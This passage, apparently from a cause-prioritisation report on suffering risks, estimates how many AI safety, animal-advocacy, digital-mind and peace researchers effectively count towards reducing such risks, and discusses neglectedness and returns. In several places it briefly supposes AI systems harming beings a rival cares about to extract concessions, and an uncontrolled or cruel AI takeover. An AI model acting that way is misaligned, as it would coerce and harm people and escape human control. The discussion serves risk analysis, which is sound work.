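| Equivalent in dedicated FTE | 20 | 60 | 138 |
| Average weight | 1.8% | 5.4% | 12.5% |

An average weight above about 15% is hard to reach without assuming ordinary AI safety work does a lot to reduce s-risks. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI takeover is the main route to an s-risk could reasonably assume that. A weight of 20% would make the 950 people in the last group alone equivalent to 190 dedicated workers. Disagreement about this group matters more than disagreement about cooperative AI, where even a weight of 100% would add only 50.

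A weight near zero seems too low. It would mean that research on malicious personas does almost nothing to reduce s-risks when OpenAI or Anthropic does it, even though CLR thinks the same topic merits most of its research staff.

### Effective resources at several weights

The next table adds the 14 FTE at CLR and CRS to McAleese's 1,100. The third column assumes that returns are logarithmic and that all of this work competes for the same opportunities.

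| Average weight for AI safety | Effective FTE | Marginal value, relative to counting only the 14 | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 1 | 9.7 |
| 1% | 25 | 0.56 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 69 | 0.20 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 124 | 0.11 | 7.8 |
| 25% | 289 | 0.05 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1,114 | 0.01 | 5.9 |

If 5% of AI safety work counts as suffering-risk reduction, which is close to the middle estimate, AI safety contributes four times as much as the two specialist organisations. One more dedicated person is then worth a fifth of what the count of 14 would suggest, and the neglectedness score falls by 1.4 points.

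Uncertainty about the size of the AI safety field matters less than uncertainty about the weight. At a 5% weight, counting 3,000 people instead of 1,100 would raise the total from 69 to 164 effective FTE. But the extra people would mostly be at the edge of the field, such as specialists in AI policy, so their average weight would probably be lower. With the headcount fixed, going from the low weight to the high one in the previous table raises the total from 34 to 152.

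The fivefold reduction at a 5% weight is probably too large for a researcher who joins the few people working on safe Pareto improvements. It is probably too small for a researcher who studies personas, because the company teams working on the same problems have more people and computing power than CLR has.

The total is also rising quickly. At McAleese's growth rates, AI safety would gain about 280 people in a year. At a weight of 5%, they would add 14 effective FTE, as many as CLR and CRS have combined.

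## How much work on animals and digital minds counts

Even if AI safety researchers succeed completely, somebody still has to decide which minds to create and how to treat them. A government with a perfectly obedient AI system could let it simulate billions of suffering minds because nobody in charge cared. Advocates for animals or digital minds try to change this indifference. Their work is usually called *moral circle expansion*, and the moral circle is the set of beings whose interests people take into account. If someone who learns to care about hens also becomes more likely to care about simulated minds, then animal advocacy reduces s-risks as a side effect.

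### From today's animals to future minds

Most future suffering might fall on animals that humans carry to other planets, or on digital minds, which could be very numerous if cheap to run. Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, cites a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that somebody will create a digital mind by 2050. He warns that the experts may have chosen the field because they already found the idea plausible. He also thinks the common claim that digital minds will vastly outnumber biological ones needs much more argument than it has received.

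Current work on animals matters at this scale only if the change in attitudes it produces meets three conditions. The change has to last until people make the important decisions, which could be decades or centuries away. It has to extend from the animals in the campaign to beings that may look and behave nothing like them. And it has to influence whoever holds power at the time, even when kindness requires them to give up something they want.

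As an invented example, suppose the chances are 30% that the change lasts, 20% that it then transfers, and 25% that the people in power then act on it. The chance of all three is 1.5%. The relevance weight compares animal work with dedicated work, so it also depends on how much an advocate whose influence survives all three steps reduces s-risks, relative to the average dedicated worker. If the advocate reduces them four times as much, the weight is 6%. If the advocate reduces them a quarter as much, it is about 0.4%.

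Wider concern could also do harm. People who love wild animals might want to fill other planets with them, and people who regard AI systems as persons might want to create a great many of them.

### Evidence that concern lasts and spreads

A good test would randomly assign some people to hear the case for farmed animals, then ask everyone months later about beings the case didn't cover, such as digital minds. A survey showing that people who care about chickens also care more about AI systems would be much weaker evidence, since some people may be more compassionate in general. In December 2024 the CLR Fund paid £18,000 towards the last year of a doctorate on the moral psychology of animals and digital minds, so at least one funder thought the question deserved more study.

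The arguments Birnbaum collects on both sides rely on history and intuition instead of experiments. He credits the philosopher Andreas Mogensen with the suggestion that factory farming persists largely because it became entrenched before people had thought seriously about it. If someone had proposed it from scratch, society would probably have rejected it. This is a reason to expect early norms to last, though in this case the norm was a bad one.

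On the other side, Birnbaum notes that costs and benefits may explain much of the moral circle's past growth better than advocacy does. Concern often collapses once it becomes expensive, and he gives animal welfare as an example. The public might lose sympathy for digital minds if an AI system took people's jobs.

Spending by animal advocates gives some indirect evidence about whether concern for some beings transfers to others. Stray Dog Institute, an American foundation, surveyed organisations that help animals farmed or caught for food. *State of the Movement 2024* (Driscoll 2025) reports that these organisations spent over six times as much on land animals as on aquatic ones. Chickens received 26% of the spending and insects hardly any. Yet by Birnbaum's figures, people kill 100 to 170 billion fish and around 450 billion shrimp each year. Concern for one kind of animal has evidently not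 produced equal effort for the rest.

But advocates may care about shrimp and still spend their money on hens because they know how to help hens. Birnbaum cites a 2019 estimate that each dollar spent on corporate campaigns affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life. The spending pattern is therefore better evidence of opportunities than of attitudes, and it can't show whether a member of the public who gives up eggs becomes more sympathetic to shrimp, let alone to digital minds.

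In 2020 the CLR Fund's managers wrote that several very active members of the s-risk community had built an activist identity around wild-animal suffering, so some people do move from animals to s-risks, or at least care about both. But this group is small. Even if all 14 FTE at CLR and CRS had come from animal advocacy, they would be under 1% of its current workforce.

### Farmed-animal advocacy

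Driscoll's survey is the best source on the size of this field. It covers 211 organisations in 50 countries. In their most recent financial year, these organisations spent a total of $259.6 million to help animals farmed or caught for food. Driscoll scaled each organisation's expenses by the share of its work that helps these animals, and excluded grants to other groups to avoid double counting.

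The total understates the whole movement's spending because some organisations didn't reply and Driscoll recruited participants in English through existing networks. The missing groups are probably small, though, and the 8% of respondents that spent $5 million or more accounted for 63% of the money.

A British survey implies a similar total. Faunalytics' *Farmed Animal Advocacy In The U.K.* summarises a Social Change Lab study, which found that 17 British groups spent £13.1 million a year and estimated that this was about 6.5% of the global total. That implies roughly £200 million ($268 million) worldwide. The two surveys may have drawn on some of the same earlier data, so their agreement only slightly strengthens the estimate.

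Driscoll's respondents reported their staff numbers in bands. Adding up the bottom of every band gives about 2,300 employees, counting anyone who works at least half time. Some of them work partly on other causes, but many organisations must have more staff than the bottom of their band. At $100,000 per worker, the money would pay for 2,600 workers. The calculations below use 2,500 FTE, which is close enough for their purposes.

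These numbers are for 2023 and 2024. Stray Dog Institute closed its next survey in September 2026 and plans to publish the results by the end of the year, according to its *State of the Movement* page. Spending rose by about 30% between the 2021 survey and Driscoll's, so a 2026 total of around $300 million would not be surprising.

Much of this work may not change anybody's values. Improving welfare standards was the largest goal, at 32% of spending, and persuading companies and institutions to adopt better standards was the largest activity. A supermarket can switch to cage-free eggs, for example, without its customers noticing. Only about a quarter of the money went to work aimed at the public. If only that work affected s-risks, the people doing it would need a weight of 4% for the whole field to average 1%.

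That might be too strict, because laws and company policies can also change what people consider normal. A ban on cages signals that hens matter, and it may remain in force after people have forgotten the campaign for it.

### Wild-animal welfare research

Wild-animal welfare gets about a fiftieth as much money. Most of it goes through Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that conducts and funds research on how wild animals fare. It had a budget of $3.77 million in 2025 and aimed for $4.1 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, once supplied more than half of the nonprofit's budget but no longer funds work in this area.

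There are a few smaller groups. Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding*, asked organisations with dedicated wild-animal work how much more funding they could use well in 2027. The five that replied gave a combined range of $3.16 million to $8.23 million. One reader estimated the field's current funding to be on the order of $5 million a year, which fits Wild Animal Initiative's budget plus about $1 million for everyone else.

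The number of workers is harder to estimate because Wild Animal Initiative gives much of its money to university scientists, who usually have other research and teaching to do. It had funded 84 research teams by late 2025. It budgets $180,000 a year for a research fellow. At that rate, $5 million would pay for 28 people, or 50 at $100,000 each. The calculations below use 40.

These organisations' beliefs make them more relevant to s-risks than ordinary conservation groups. Rethink Priorities' *A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare* explains that they consider natural harms such as hunger and disease as important as harms that humans cause, and that they don't assume protecting a habitat is good for the animals in it. Someone with that outlook would probably hesitate to send wildlife to another planet.

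Their projects are mostly about animals alive today. Wild Animal Initiative has given a lot of its grant money to research on rodents, and one of its top priorities for new funding is contraception that could replace rat poison. Such contraception could spare many rats a slow death, but it has little to do with s-risks. The CLR Fund made two small grants in November 2022 that are much more relevant. One was $7,000 for research on the ethics of panspermia, the spreading of life to other worlds. The other was £8,000 to free a doctoral student from teaching so they could study long-term wild-animal suffering.

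It is also too early to say how much the field will achieve. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Wild Animal Initiative* (2025), a review by a group that recommends charities, found promising signs that academics new to animal welfare were joining, but very limited evidence that the outreach programme was achieving its later goals. In 2026, Wild Animal Initiative's *WAI is starting phase 3 of field building* acknowledged that the science still depended almost entirely on the organisation's funding. Critics replied that seven years of work had not yet helped any animals. If the field shrank after Wild Animal Initiative stopped funding it, the attitudes it promotes would have less time to take hold.

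### How the CLR Fund judged two grants

The CLR Fund's managers twice had to decide whether general work on wild animals was worth funding with s-risk money, and they explained both decisions.

The first was the 2019 grant to Wild Animal Initiative, which the managers approved despite doubting that the research served the fund's main priorities. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, they thought it "might help improve concern for suffering prevention". They were keen on research into whether improvements in wild animals' lives could last or be reversed, but found some of the applicants' expectations too optimistic.

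A year later they gave $47,409 to Animal Ethics, an advocacy group that wanted to bring wild-animal suffering into academic research and the wider animal movement. They explained their reasons more fully this time. They tentatively believed that careful work on the subject could change people's moral outlook for a long time, partly by teaching the habit of "identifying problems as problems" even when they are inconvenient. Wild-animal suffering is good practice for this because most people regard nature as either good or nobody's fault.

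The managers also worried that careless advocates might call for destroying rainforests to prevent the suffering in them, which could discredit concern for suffering in general. They trusted Animal Ethics to avoid this, but said they would investigate whether such work was robustly valuable before giving more. The fund has not made another grant to either organisation.

These decisions suggest a weight above zero and well below 100%, at least for those two projects. The managers could have kept the money for later if they had considered the work worthless for s-risks. If they had considered it as good as dedicated research, they would presumably have funded such work again. The average weight for the field should be lower, because both applicants were thinking about the long-term future and most researchers who study wild mice are not. A weight of 5% seems reasonable for wild-animal work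 as a whole, though the managers never gave a number and might disagree with this one.

### Digital-mind research

Birnbaum estimated in January 2026 that the digital minds field had "likely fewer than 50 full-time workers" and funding "probably in the low millions". He did not say how he arrived at either figure. About 150 people had attended a recent conference on AI consciousness and welfare run by the nonprofit Eleos AI, but he thought the number of full-time equivalents was much smaller.

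The field has probably grown since then. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, the first issue of a newsletter, the subject had been a niche topic, but a growing number of researchers, AI companies and funders took it seriously in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both hired people to work on it. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs its own funds, accepted applications to its *Request for Proposals* until July 2026. It expected grants to be between $50,000 and $2 million each, and also offered fellowships paying up to $150,000 a year. A single $2 million grant would be a sizeable addition to a field with a few million dollars.

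Larger funding figures for this field usually include money for other causes. Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million in 2025, but that total also covers AI safety and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025) lists a core budget of $7.5 million, which pays for work on global health, farmed animals and surveys as well as digital consciousness.

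The estimates for Macroscopic already include some of the money. Macroscopic joined Longview and another funder in a 2025 programme, which zdgroff (2025) announced for Longview in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*.

| Field | Money per year | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed-animal advocacy | $260 million | about 2,500 |
| Wild-animal welfare | about $5 million | 28–50 |
| Digital minds | low millions | fewer than 50, as of January 2026 |

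About 97% of these workers are in farmed-animal advocacy, so a single weight for the combined total would effectively be a weight for that work and hide the smaller fields that are probably closer to s-risks.

### Early norms and the far future

Some people doubt that digital-mind research has much to do with the far future either. In a discussion of Longview's funds on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter declined to endorse its Digital Sentience Fund. He worried that building the field mostly recruits people to ask whether current AI systems are conscious and how to improve their welfare in the short term. He would rather they studied how to influence what von Neumann probes (hypothetical self-replicating spacecraft) will eventually fill the universe with. He saw almost no value in recruiting them because he doubted that anyone could steer them towards that question later. He held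 this view weakly and said he had not looked into the fund closely.

The fund's manager replied that a good long-term future was his main goal too, and that he considered broad research and field-building among the best ways to get there. Another participant explained that such work could help because a political decision will probably determine which minds people create in large numbers, and experts will influence it only if they already have a good reputation, relationships with the people involved and some idea of what to recommend. These take years to build, and studying present AI systems is one way to build them.

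Longview's 2026 call for proposals partly supports both sides. It prioritizes work with effects in the near or medium term, as the critic feared. But it also asks for research on how law and politics should treat AI systems, on the grounds that society may soon make lasting choices about this. zdgroff (2026) adds in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* that researchers have neglected valence (whether an experience feels good or bad) compared with whether AI systems are conscious at all.

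Valence matters a lot for s-risks because a conscious system that can't feel bad can't suffer. An engineer who knew which designs can suffer could avoid using them in simulations that might otherwise cause an incidental s-risk. A test for consciousness alone would be less useful because it couldn't distinguish a happy simulation from a miserable one.

Specialists, at least, widely support building institutions early. In the interviews behind *Digital minds governance* (2026), all 25 experts who discussed international coordination among experts thought it was a good strategy. But even if they are right, such coordination might have no influence on what happens centuries from now.

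Birnbaum's strongest doubt is about timing. If humans build advanced AI that shares their values before digital minds become numerous, that AI could probably repeat today's research faster and better. The present work would then matter mainly because it persuades people to ask the question and helps them judge the answer. He left the Eleos conference thinking that the stakes could be enormous but that people currently have less influence over the outcome than he had supposed.

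The work could also interfere with AI safety. Longview warns that excessive sympathy for AI models might stop people from taking steps to reduce risks. If that made a takeover by a cruel AI system more likely, it could increase s-risks.

### A weight of 1% on each field

The next table weights every field at 1% and adds the result to the 14 FTE at CLR and CRS. As before, it assumes that returns are logarithmic and that everyone competes for the same opportunities.

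| Field added | FTE in field | Added at 1% | Effective total | Marginal value, relative to counting only the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed-animal advocacy | 2,500 | 25 | 39 | 0.36 |
| Wild-animal welfare | 40 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 0.97 |
| Digital minds | 50 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 0.97 |
| All three | 2,590 | 25.9 | 39.9 | 0.35 |

Giving farmed-animal advocacy a weight of 1% nearly triples the total, and a weight of 0.56% would double it. Digital minds would need a weight of 28% to double the total, and wild-animal welfare would need 35%.

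Counting money instead of workers gives a smaller correction for farmed animals. One percent of $259.6 million is $2.6 million. Adding that to the $2.2 million that CLR and CRS planned to spend gives $4.8 million, which would cut the value of another dollar to 46% of its former level. The correction is smaller because CLR and CRS spend more per worker than the animal groups do.

The evidence on transfer described above is too weak to show whether farmed-animal advocacy should get a weight of 1% or 0.1%. The uniform figure is also too low for digital-mind research, which deals directly with beings that might suffer in an s-risk. The guesses below give each field its own range.

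| Field | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed-animal advocacy | 0% (0 FTE) | 0.2% (5 FTE) | 1% (25 FTE) |
| Wild-animal welfare | 1% (0.4 FTE) | 5% (2 FTE) | 10% (4 FTE) |
| Digital minds | 5% (2.5 FTE) | 20% (10 FTE) | 50% (25 FTE) |
| Total added | 3 FTE | 17 FTE | 54 FTE |
| Marginal value, relative to counting only the 14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

In the middle column, work on digital minds makes up more than half of the added work but involves only 2% of the people. Someone who thinks attitudes to animals transfer easily would count more work from animals than from digital minds, and a weight of 2% for farmed animals would alone add 50 FTE.

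These additions matter less to someone who already counts AI safety. At the 5% weight from the previous section, the middle column raises the total from 69 FTE to 86. The value of one more dedicated worker then falls by another 20%, compared with 55% if AI safety counts for nothing.

Even that may be too large a discount for most of CLR's work, because a campaign for hens doesn't solve any of the problems that a researcher on safe Pareto improvements would solve. The campaign is a closer substitute for CRS's arguments that people should give more weight to suffering. A new employee at CRS would be adding to related arguments that thousands of animal advocates already make.

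## How much peace and conflict research counts

Advocates for animals and digital minds mostly work against indifference. Their arguments help little when someone causes suffering on purpose, since a torturer already knows that the victim can suffer. Deliberate harm often arises from conflict, so research on how to prevent wars might also reduce agential s-risks.

DiGiovanni describes several ways this harm could happen. An AI system might hurt beings that a rival cares about to win concessions, even if neither system wants the harm for its own sake. The winners of a war might punish their enemies far more than deterrence requires, because many people feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. A cruel ruler might torture people for pleasure and use advanced technology to continue indefinitely. 80,000 Hours gives international cooperation as an example of a broad remedy, because it would weaken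 the incentives for war, hostage-taking and torture.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, calls conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks. Knutsson mainly means conflicts that could lead to astronomical suffering, but peace researchers study many conflicts that are nothing like that.

### Three peace research institutes

The accounts of three large European institutes give a lower bound on the size of the field. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is best known for its databases on arms sales and military spending. Its 2025 spending comes from its *Annual Review 2025* (2026), and its latest staff figures come from its *Annual Report for 2024*. The figures for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) come from the Research Council of Norway's *Årsrapport 2025 for forskningsinstitutter omfattet av retningslinjer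 for statlig grunnbevilgning* (2026), and those for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) come from its own *Facts and Figures*. The conversions assume ten Swedish kronor or Norwegian kroner to the dollar and $1.15 to the euro.

| Institute | Spending or budget, 2025 | Staff | Researchers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | SEK 109.5m ($11m) | 76 (2024) | 49 |
| PRIO | NOK 168.2m ($17m) | 85.5 | 66 |
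| PRIF | €13.0m ($15m) | 112 | 74 |
| Total | $43m | about 270 | about 190 |

The total of 270 slightly overstates full-time equivalents because PRIF's figure is a headcount. PRIO employed an average of 112 people in 2025, who together did 85.5 full-time years of work. If PRIF has a similar share of part-time staff, the total is closer to 250.

Even so, the three institutes have almost 20 times as many staff and almost 20 times as much money as CLR and CRS, so it makes little difference here whether one counts people or dollars.

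The whole field is much larger than SIPRI, PRIO and PRIF, since many peace researchers work at universities or other institutes. Its boundaries are also unclear. For example, the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs employed 71.8 full-time equivalents (FTE) in 2025, but only one of its five research groups is named after peace and conflict. If, as a guess, SIPRI, PRIO and PRIF employ a tenth of the world's peace and conflict researchers and their support staff, the total is about 2,700 FTE.

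A survey of philanthropic grants would miss most of this work. In 2024, governments supplied about two-thirds of SIPRI's SEK 104.5 million income, while private research foundations supplied SEK 7.8 million. Relying on government funding makes the institutes vulnerable to changes in public budgets. The Swedish foreign ministry cut its strategic funding for SIPRI from SEK 32.5 million in 2022 to SEK 15 million in 2024, and SIPRI's average staff fell from 82 to 76 in 2024. PRIO lost 6.7 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025. AI safety has been growing by more than 20% a year, so peace research will probably make up a shrinking share of the work that overlaps with s-risk reduction.

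These figures cover research, which is the closest match to what CLR and CRS do, and leave out the people who try to make peace directly. SIPRI reports that conflict prevention gets less than 4% of official development aid. Since that aid comes to well over $100 billion a year, prevention may receive several billion dollars, perhaps a hundred times what the three institutes spend. Military budgets are larger still. Lockheed Martin alone had arms revenues of $64.65 billion in 2024, and many governments would argue that their weapons prevent wars by deterring attackers. Counting this spending would make any problem connected with war look crowded, even if nobody was studying it.

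### Why bargaining fails

The bargaining theory of war is the best example of conflict research that s-risk researchers use. Wars are puzzling because they destroy things that both sides want. Suppose states A and B both claim territory worth 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would do better with any settlement that gave A between 50 and 70. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders might still fail to agree on such a settlement.

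One reason is private information. Suppose B thinks there is a 25% chance that A is as strong as in the first example, and a 75% chance that A is weaker and would win only 40% of the time. A weak A would accept 30, but a strong A would insist on 50. If B offers 50, A accepts either way and B keeps 50. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, while a strong A goes to war, from which B expects 30. That averages 60, so B makes the low offer and runs a 25% risk of war. A strong A would like to warn B, but B couldn't rely on the warning because a weak A would give the same one.

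Another reason is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose A would win 60% of the time today but 90% of the time next year. Next year, war would be worth nothing to B, so A could demand all the territory. War today is worth only 30 to B, so both sides would do better than fighting if B permanently kept a share of 35. But nothing would make A keep that promise once it was stronger, so B attacks now.

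DiGiovanni argues that these causes would also apply to conflicts between AI systems, to the extent that the systems behave like rational players. S-risk researchers could therefore use an existing list of causes instead of compiling their own.

The remedies needed more new work, because AI systems may be able to do things that states can't. For example, one program might be able to read another's code, while a state can't give a rival direct access to its intentions. In the theory of *program equilibrium*, which began in economics and computer science, each player submits a program that can inspect the other player's program. One such program cooperates only if the other is an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the difference and not cooperate. Oesterheld has worked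 on more robust versions, and DiGiovanni and Clifton have studied when agents would reveal the private information that might otherwise lead them to fight.

AI systems may also face bargaining problems that human negotiators can usually avoid. If two companies train their systems separately, one system might learn that an equal split is fair and the other that whoever contributed more should get more. Each could then reject a deal that was generous by the other's standard. DiGiovanni suggests that coordination between the companies could reduce this risk. Researchers have also proposed *surrogate goals*, which involve changing an AI system's goals so that threats against it do less damage, an approach that would make little sense as advice to a government.

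People with s-risks in mind, including DiGiovanni, Clifton and Oesterheld, did much of this adaptation, and the CLR Fund paid for Wellman's bargaining project. This suggests giving the average peace researcher today a low relevance weight. Political scientists' work on why wars start has helped s-risk researchers, but most of it was finished before anyone used the term "s-risk".

### Malevolent and fanatical leaders

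*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) starts from the finding in personality psychology that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. As DiGiovanni explains, this is worrying because people who enjoy causing pain may also be unusually manipulative and keen on power. A sadist who is also good at politics could end up running a country.

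The new step was to ask what a malevolent person might do with future technology. Past tyrants grew old, and most depended on officials and soldiers who could turn against them. A tyrant with obedient AI systems might need far fewer people, and could use those systems to keep the regime's goals in place even after dying. Althaus and Baumann were therefore interested in preventing malevolent people from gaining power. Knutsson lists later proposals, including political measures and genetic selection against malevolent traits. DiGiovanni adds better security at AI companies, to prevent the theft of powerful systems, and stronger checks on the companies' leaders.

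Peace researchers study some related questions. One PRIO publication that Forskningsrådet highlights for 2025 used experiments and repeated surveys in Ukraine to find out which traits citizens value in a wartime leader. If war makes voters more willing to accept ruthless leaders, preventing war would also make it harder for such people to gain power. But a study of voters can't show how to stop an executive from taking over an AI company.

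Fanatics are a separate problem because they don't have to enjoy cruelty. A leader may be kind to friends and still sincerely believe that unbelievers or traitors deserve endless punishment, so screening leaders for psychopathy could miss a fanatic. DiGiovanni notes that the wish for retribution is much more common than the wish to cause suffering indiscriminately, and that hostility towards outsiders can strengthen it.

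The peace institutes do more relevant work here. PRIF has a research group on radicalisation, terrorism and the prevention of extremism, with projects on how people become radicalised on gaming platforms and how they leave extremist movements. These projects mostly study followers and recruits, whereas an s-risk would probably require a fanatic who controls advanced technology. But such a leader may need a movement to gain that control.

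Knutsson thinks s-risk researchers have paid too little attention to dangerous ideas. The philosopher John Leslie listed ideas that could make human extinction more likely, including the belief that justice requires carrying out a threat of revenge. Knutsson suggests making a similar list for s-risks. It might include the view that creating more happy lives is worth an increase in extreme suffering.

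The earlier counts of staff and funding already cover Baumann's work at CRS and Althaus's at Macroscopic.

### Ordinary wars and extreme ones

The case for a higher weight is that peace helps with many s-risks at once. DiGiovanni points out that cooperation between countries would slow the technological races that make conflict more dangerous, and that stable democracies are harder for malevolent people to take over. Compromise might also help with incidental s-risks. If political parties bargain instead of trying to defeat each other completely, a small minority that cares about digital minds might win some protection for them. Such broad work could also reduce s-risks that nobody has thought of yet.

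Knutsson makes a related case for helping the victims of today's wars of aggression. If that help also makes them better able to defend themselves, aggressors gain less, and future leaders may be less tempted to start such wars. The victims benefit even if this long-term effect never occurs. Knutsson is tentative about the effect, and it would be hard to measure.

The case against counting this research depends on how much more suffering an extreme conflict would cause than an ordinary war. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 ordinary wars will each cause one unit of suffering, and that there is a 1% chance of an extreme conflict that would cause a million. The expected total is 10,100 units, only 100 of them from ordinary wars. Preventing half of those wars would reduce the total by 50 units, while cutting the chance of the extreme conflict from 1% to 0.9% would reduce it by 1,000.

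The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether general peace work lowers that 1%. It would if extreme conflicts grow out of ordinary ones or if the same institutions prevent both, but it might not if the extreme conflict is between AI systems that bargain in seconds, without involving human peace institutions. A peaceful world can also be terrible. A global dictatorship with no rivals might fight no wars, and 80,000 Hours mentions perpetual totalitarian rule as one outcome that could be worse than extinction.

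How much of the institutes' work counts also depends on its subject. In 2025 SIPRI published research on how military AI could affect nuclear escalation, and held a workshop on bias in military AI that included participants from OpenAI and the International Committee of the Red Cross. This work has a plausible connection with wars between technologically advanced powers. SIPRI also published on solar power in Somalia and discussed wetland restoration in Ukraine. That work may do a lot of good, but probably hardly any of the good comes from preventing s-risks.

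### Low weights on a large field

The table adds peace research to the 14 FTE at CLR and CRS, using both the staff of the three institutes and the guess for the whole field. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier tables.

| Average weight | Effective FTE, counting the three institutes (270) | Marginal value | Effective FTE, counting the whole field (2,700) | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
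| 0% | 14 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 14.3 | 0.98 | 16.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.5% | 15.4 | 0.91 | 27.5 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 16.7 | 0.84 | 41 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 0.51 | 149 | 0.09 |

Giving the whole field of peace and conflict research a weight of about 0.5% is enough to halve the value of one more dedicated worker. If only the three institutes count, the weight has to be about 5% to have the same effect. The size of the field therefore matters as much as the weight, unlike in AI safety, which at least has a published headcount.

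One way to estimate the average weight is to guess that a fifth of the field, or 540 people, works on escalation between major powers, threats, or dangerous leaders and movements. Weighting these people at 2% each gives 10.8 FTE, and weighting the other 2,160 at 0.1% gives 2.2. The total is 13 FTE, an average weight of about 0.5%. Lowering the two weights to 0.5% and zero gives only 2.7 FTE, while raising them to 5% and 0.5% gives about 38.

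Someone who counts AI safety at 5% and uses the middle estimate for animals and digital minds has a total of 86 FTE. Adding 13 FTE for peace research raises the total to 99 and lowers the value of one more dedicated worker by another 13%.

For some dedicated workers, this correction may even go in the wrong direction. The formula assumes that peace researchers use up the best opportunities, but bargaining theory created opportunities for CLR. A researcher who joins CLR to study conflict between AI systems can start from Fearon's list of causes, and is probably more productive because of it. The discount makes more sense for someone who joins CRS to promote international cooperation, since a great many people already do that.

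## Whether a small field makes extra work more valuable

Every estimate of marginal value so far has assumed logarithmic returns, under which someone joining a field of 14 does about ten times as much good as someone joining a field of 140. Staff lists and accounts can't show whether that assumption is true. It could be wrong if early work achieves little by itself, or if other people have stayed out of the field for good reasons.

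### Percentages and the slope of returns

A gift of $100 to a charity that has received $100,000 raises its resources by 0.1%, while a gift of $200 to a charity that has received $1 million raises its resources by only 0.02%. Critics of the neglectedness rule object that this percentage depends mostly on what other people gave earlier and does not measure how quickly returns fall.

Defenders reply that the slope belongs in the solvability ratio, an *elasticity* that measures the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% added to resources. Suppose every dollar does equal good at both charities. A 1% increase costs $1,000 at the first and $10,000 at the second, so the increase at the second does ten times as much good. The second charity's higher solvability exactly offsets its lower neglectedness, so the next dollar correctly gets the same value in the framework at either charity.

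The reply works for additions that are small compared with existing resources, and one researcher joining 14 is small enough. But it requires an estimate of solvability that takes the size of the field into account. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that 80,000 Hours gave its listed problems nearly constant solvability scores, so differences in neglectedness passed almost unchanged into the total. It suggests assuming that less crowded problems are also less solvable until there is better evidence. For s-risks, that would mean starting from a below-average solvability score.

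A short post on the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page accepts neglectedness as a way to scan thousands of possible causes, but recommends looking directly at what extra resources would achieve when discussing a particular cause. That is good advice for a charity that hands out bed nets, but it is harder to follow for s-risks because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a researcher prevented. People therefore fall back on counting how many people work on them.

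### Work that pays off only when finished

Some projects do almost no good until they are complete. A vaccine that nearly works protects nobody, and a policy for safe Pareto improvements achieves little until an AI company adopts it. If such a project needs a fixed amount of effort, somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so the first year of work is worth as much as the last. Critics conclude that diminishing returns don't apply to these problems.

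The usual argument is that nobody knows in advance how much work a project needs, so each extra person-year has some chance of finishing it. How that chance changes as work accumulates depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose a project will take between 10 and 1,000 person-years, and every tenfold range is equally likely. The next person-year has a 1.2% chance of finishing the project after 20 person-years without success, and a 0.31% chance after 200. Neglect therefore still makes the next person-year more valuable, but by a factor of four, rather than the factor of ten that logarithmic returns would give.

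If every number of years between 10 and 1,000 is equally likely, the advantage disappears. The chance is then 0.10% after 20 years and 0.13% after 200. The first kind of uncertainty seems closer to the truth for s-risk research, since people disagree about its difficulty by orders of magnitude, but that is a judgement about the problem that counting workers can't confirm.

### Set-up costs

In 2020 saulius described several animal-welfare problems that almost nobody worked on, including baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes. Anyone who started work on one of them would lack mentors and prior work, and would probably have to found an organisation staffed by beginners and persuade donors to care about a problem they had never heard of. By contrast, a donor who wanted to support a suicide hotline could fund people who already knew how to run one.

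He considered this only a minor argument against new causes, because a first attempt may reveal a lot about whether a cause is promising. Set-up costs are a reason to avoid a small, isolated effort, but someone willing to invest enough to cover them may then find very good returns.

The result is an S-shaped curve. Total benefit rises slowly at first while people work out what to do, then steeply as they specialise and build on each other's results, and finally levels off as the good opportunities run out. One simple formula with this shape is

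good done = 100 × R² ÷ (R² + h²),

where R is the number of workers and h is the number at which they achieve half of everything achievable. The table shows what particular workers add for two invented values of h.

| Worker | Good added if h = 15 | Good added if h = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 10th | 4.3 | 0.71 |
| 15th | 3.4 | 0.99 |
| 29th | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 50th | 0.31 | 1.0 |

On both curves the tenth worker adds far more than the first. A fifteenth worker, joining the 14 FTE at CLR and CRS, would be just past the peak if h is 15 and well short of it if h is 50. Because a count of 14 is compatible with either value, doubling the field could cut the value of the next person by about two-thirds (h = 15) or raise it by about 30% (h = 50).

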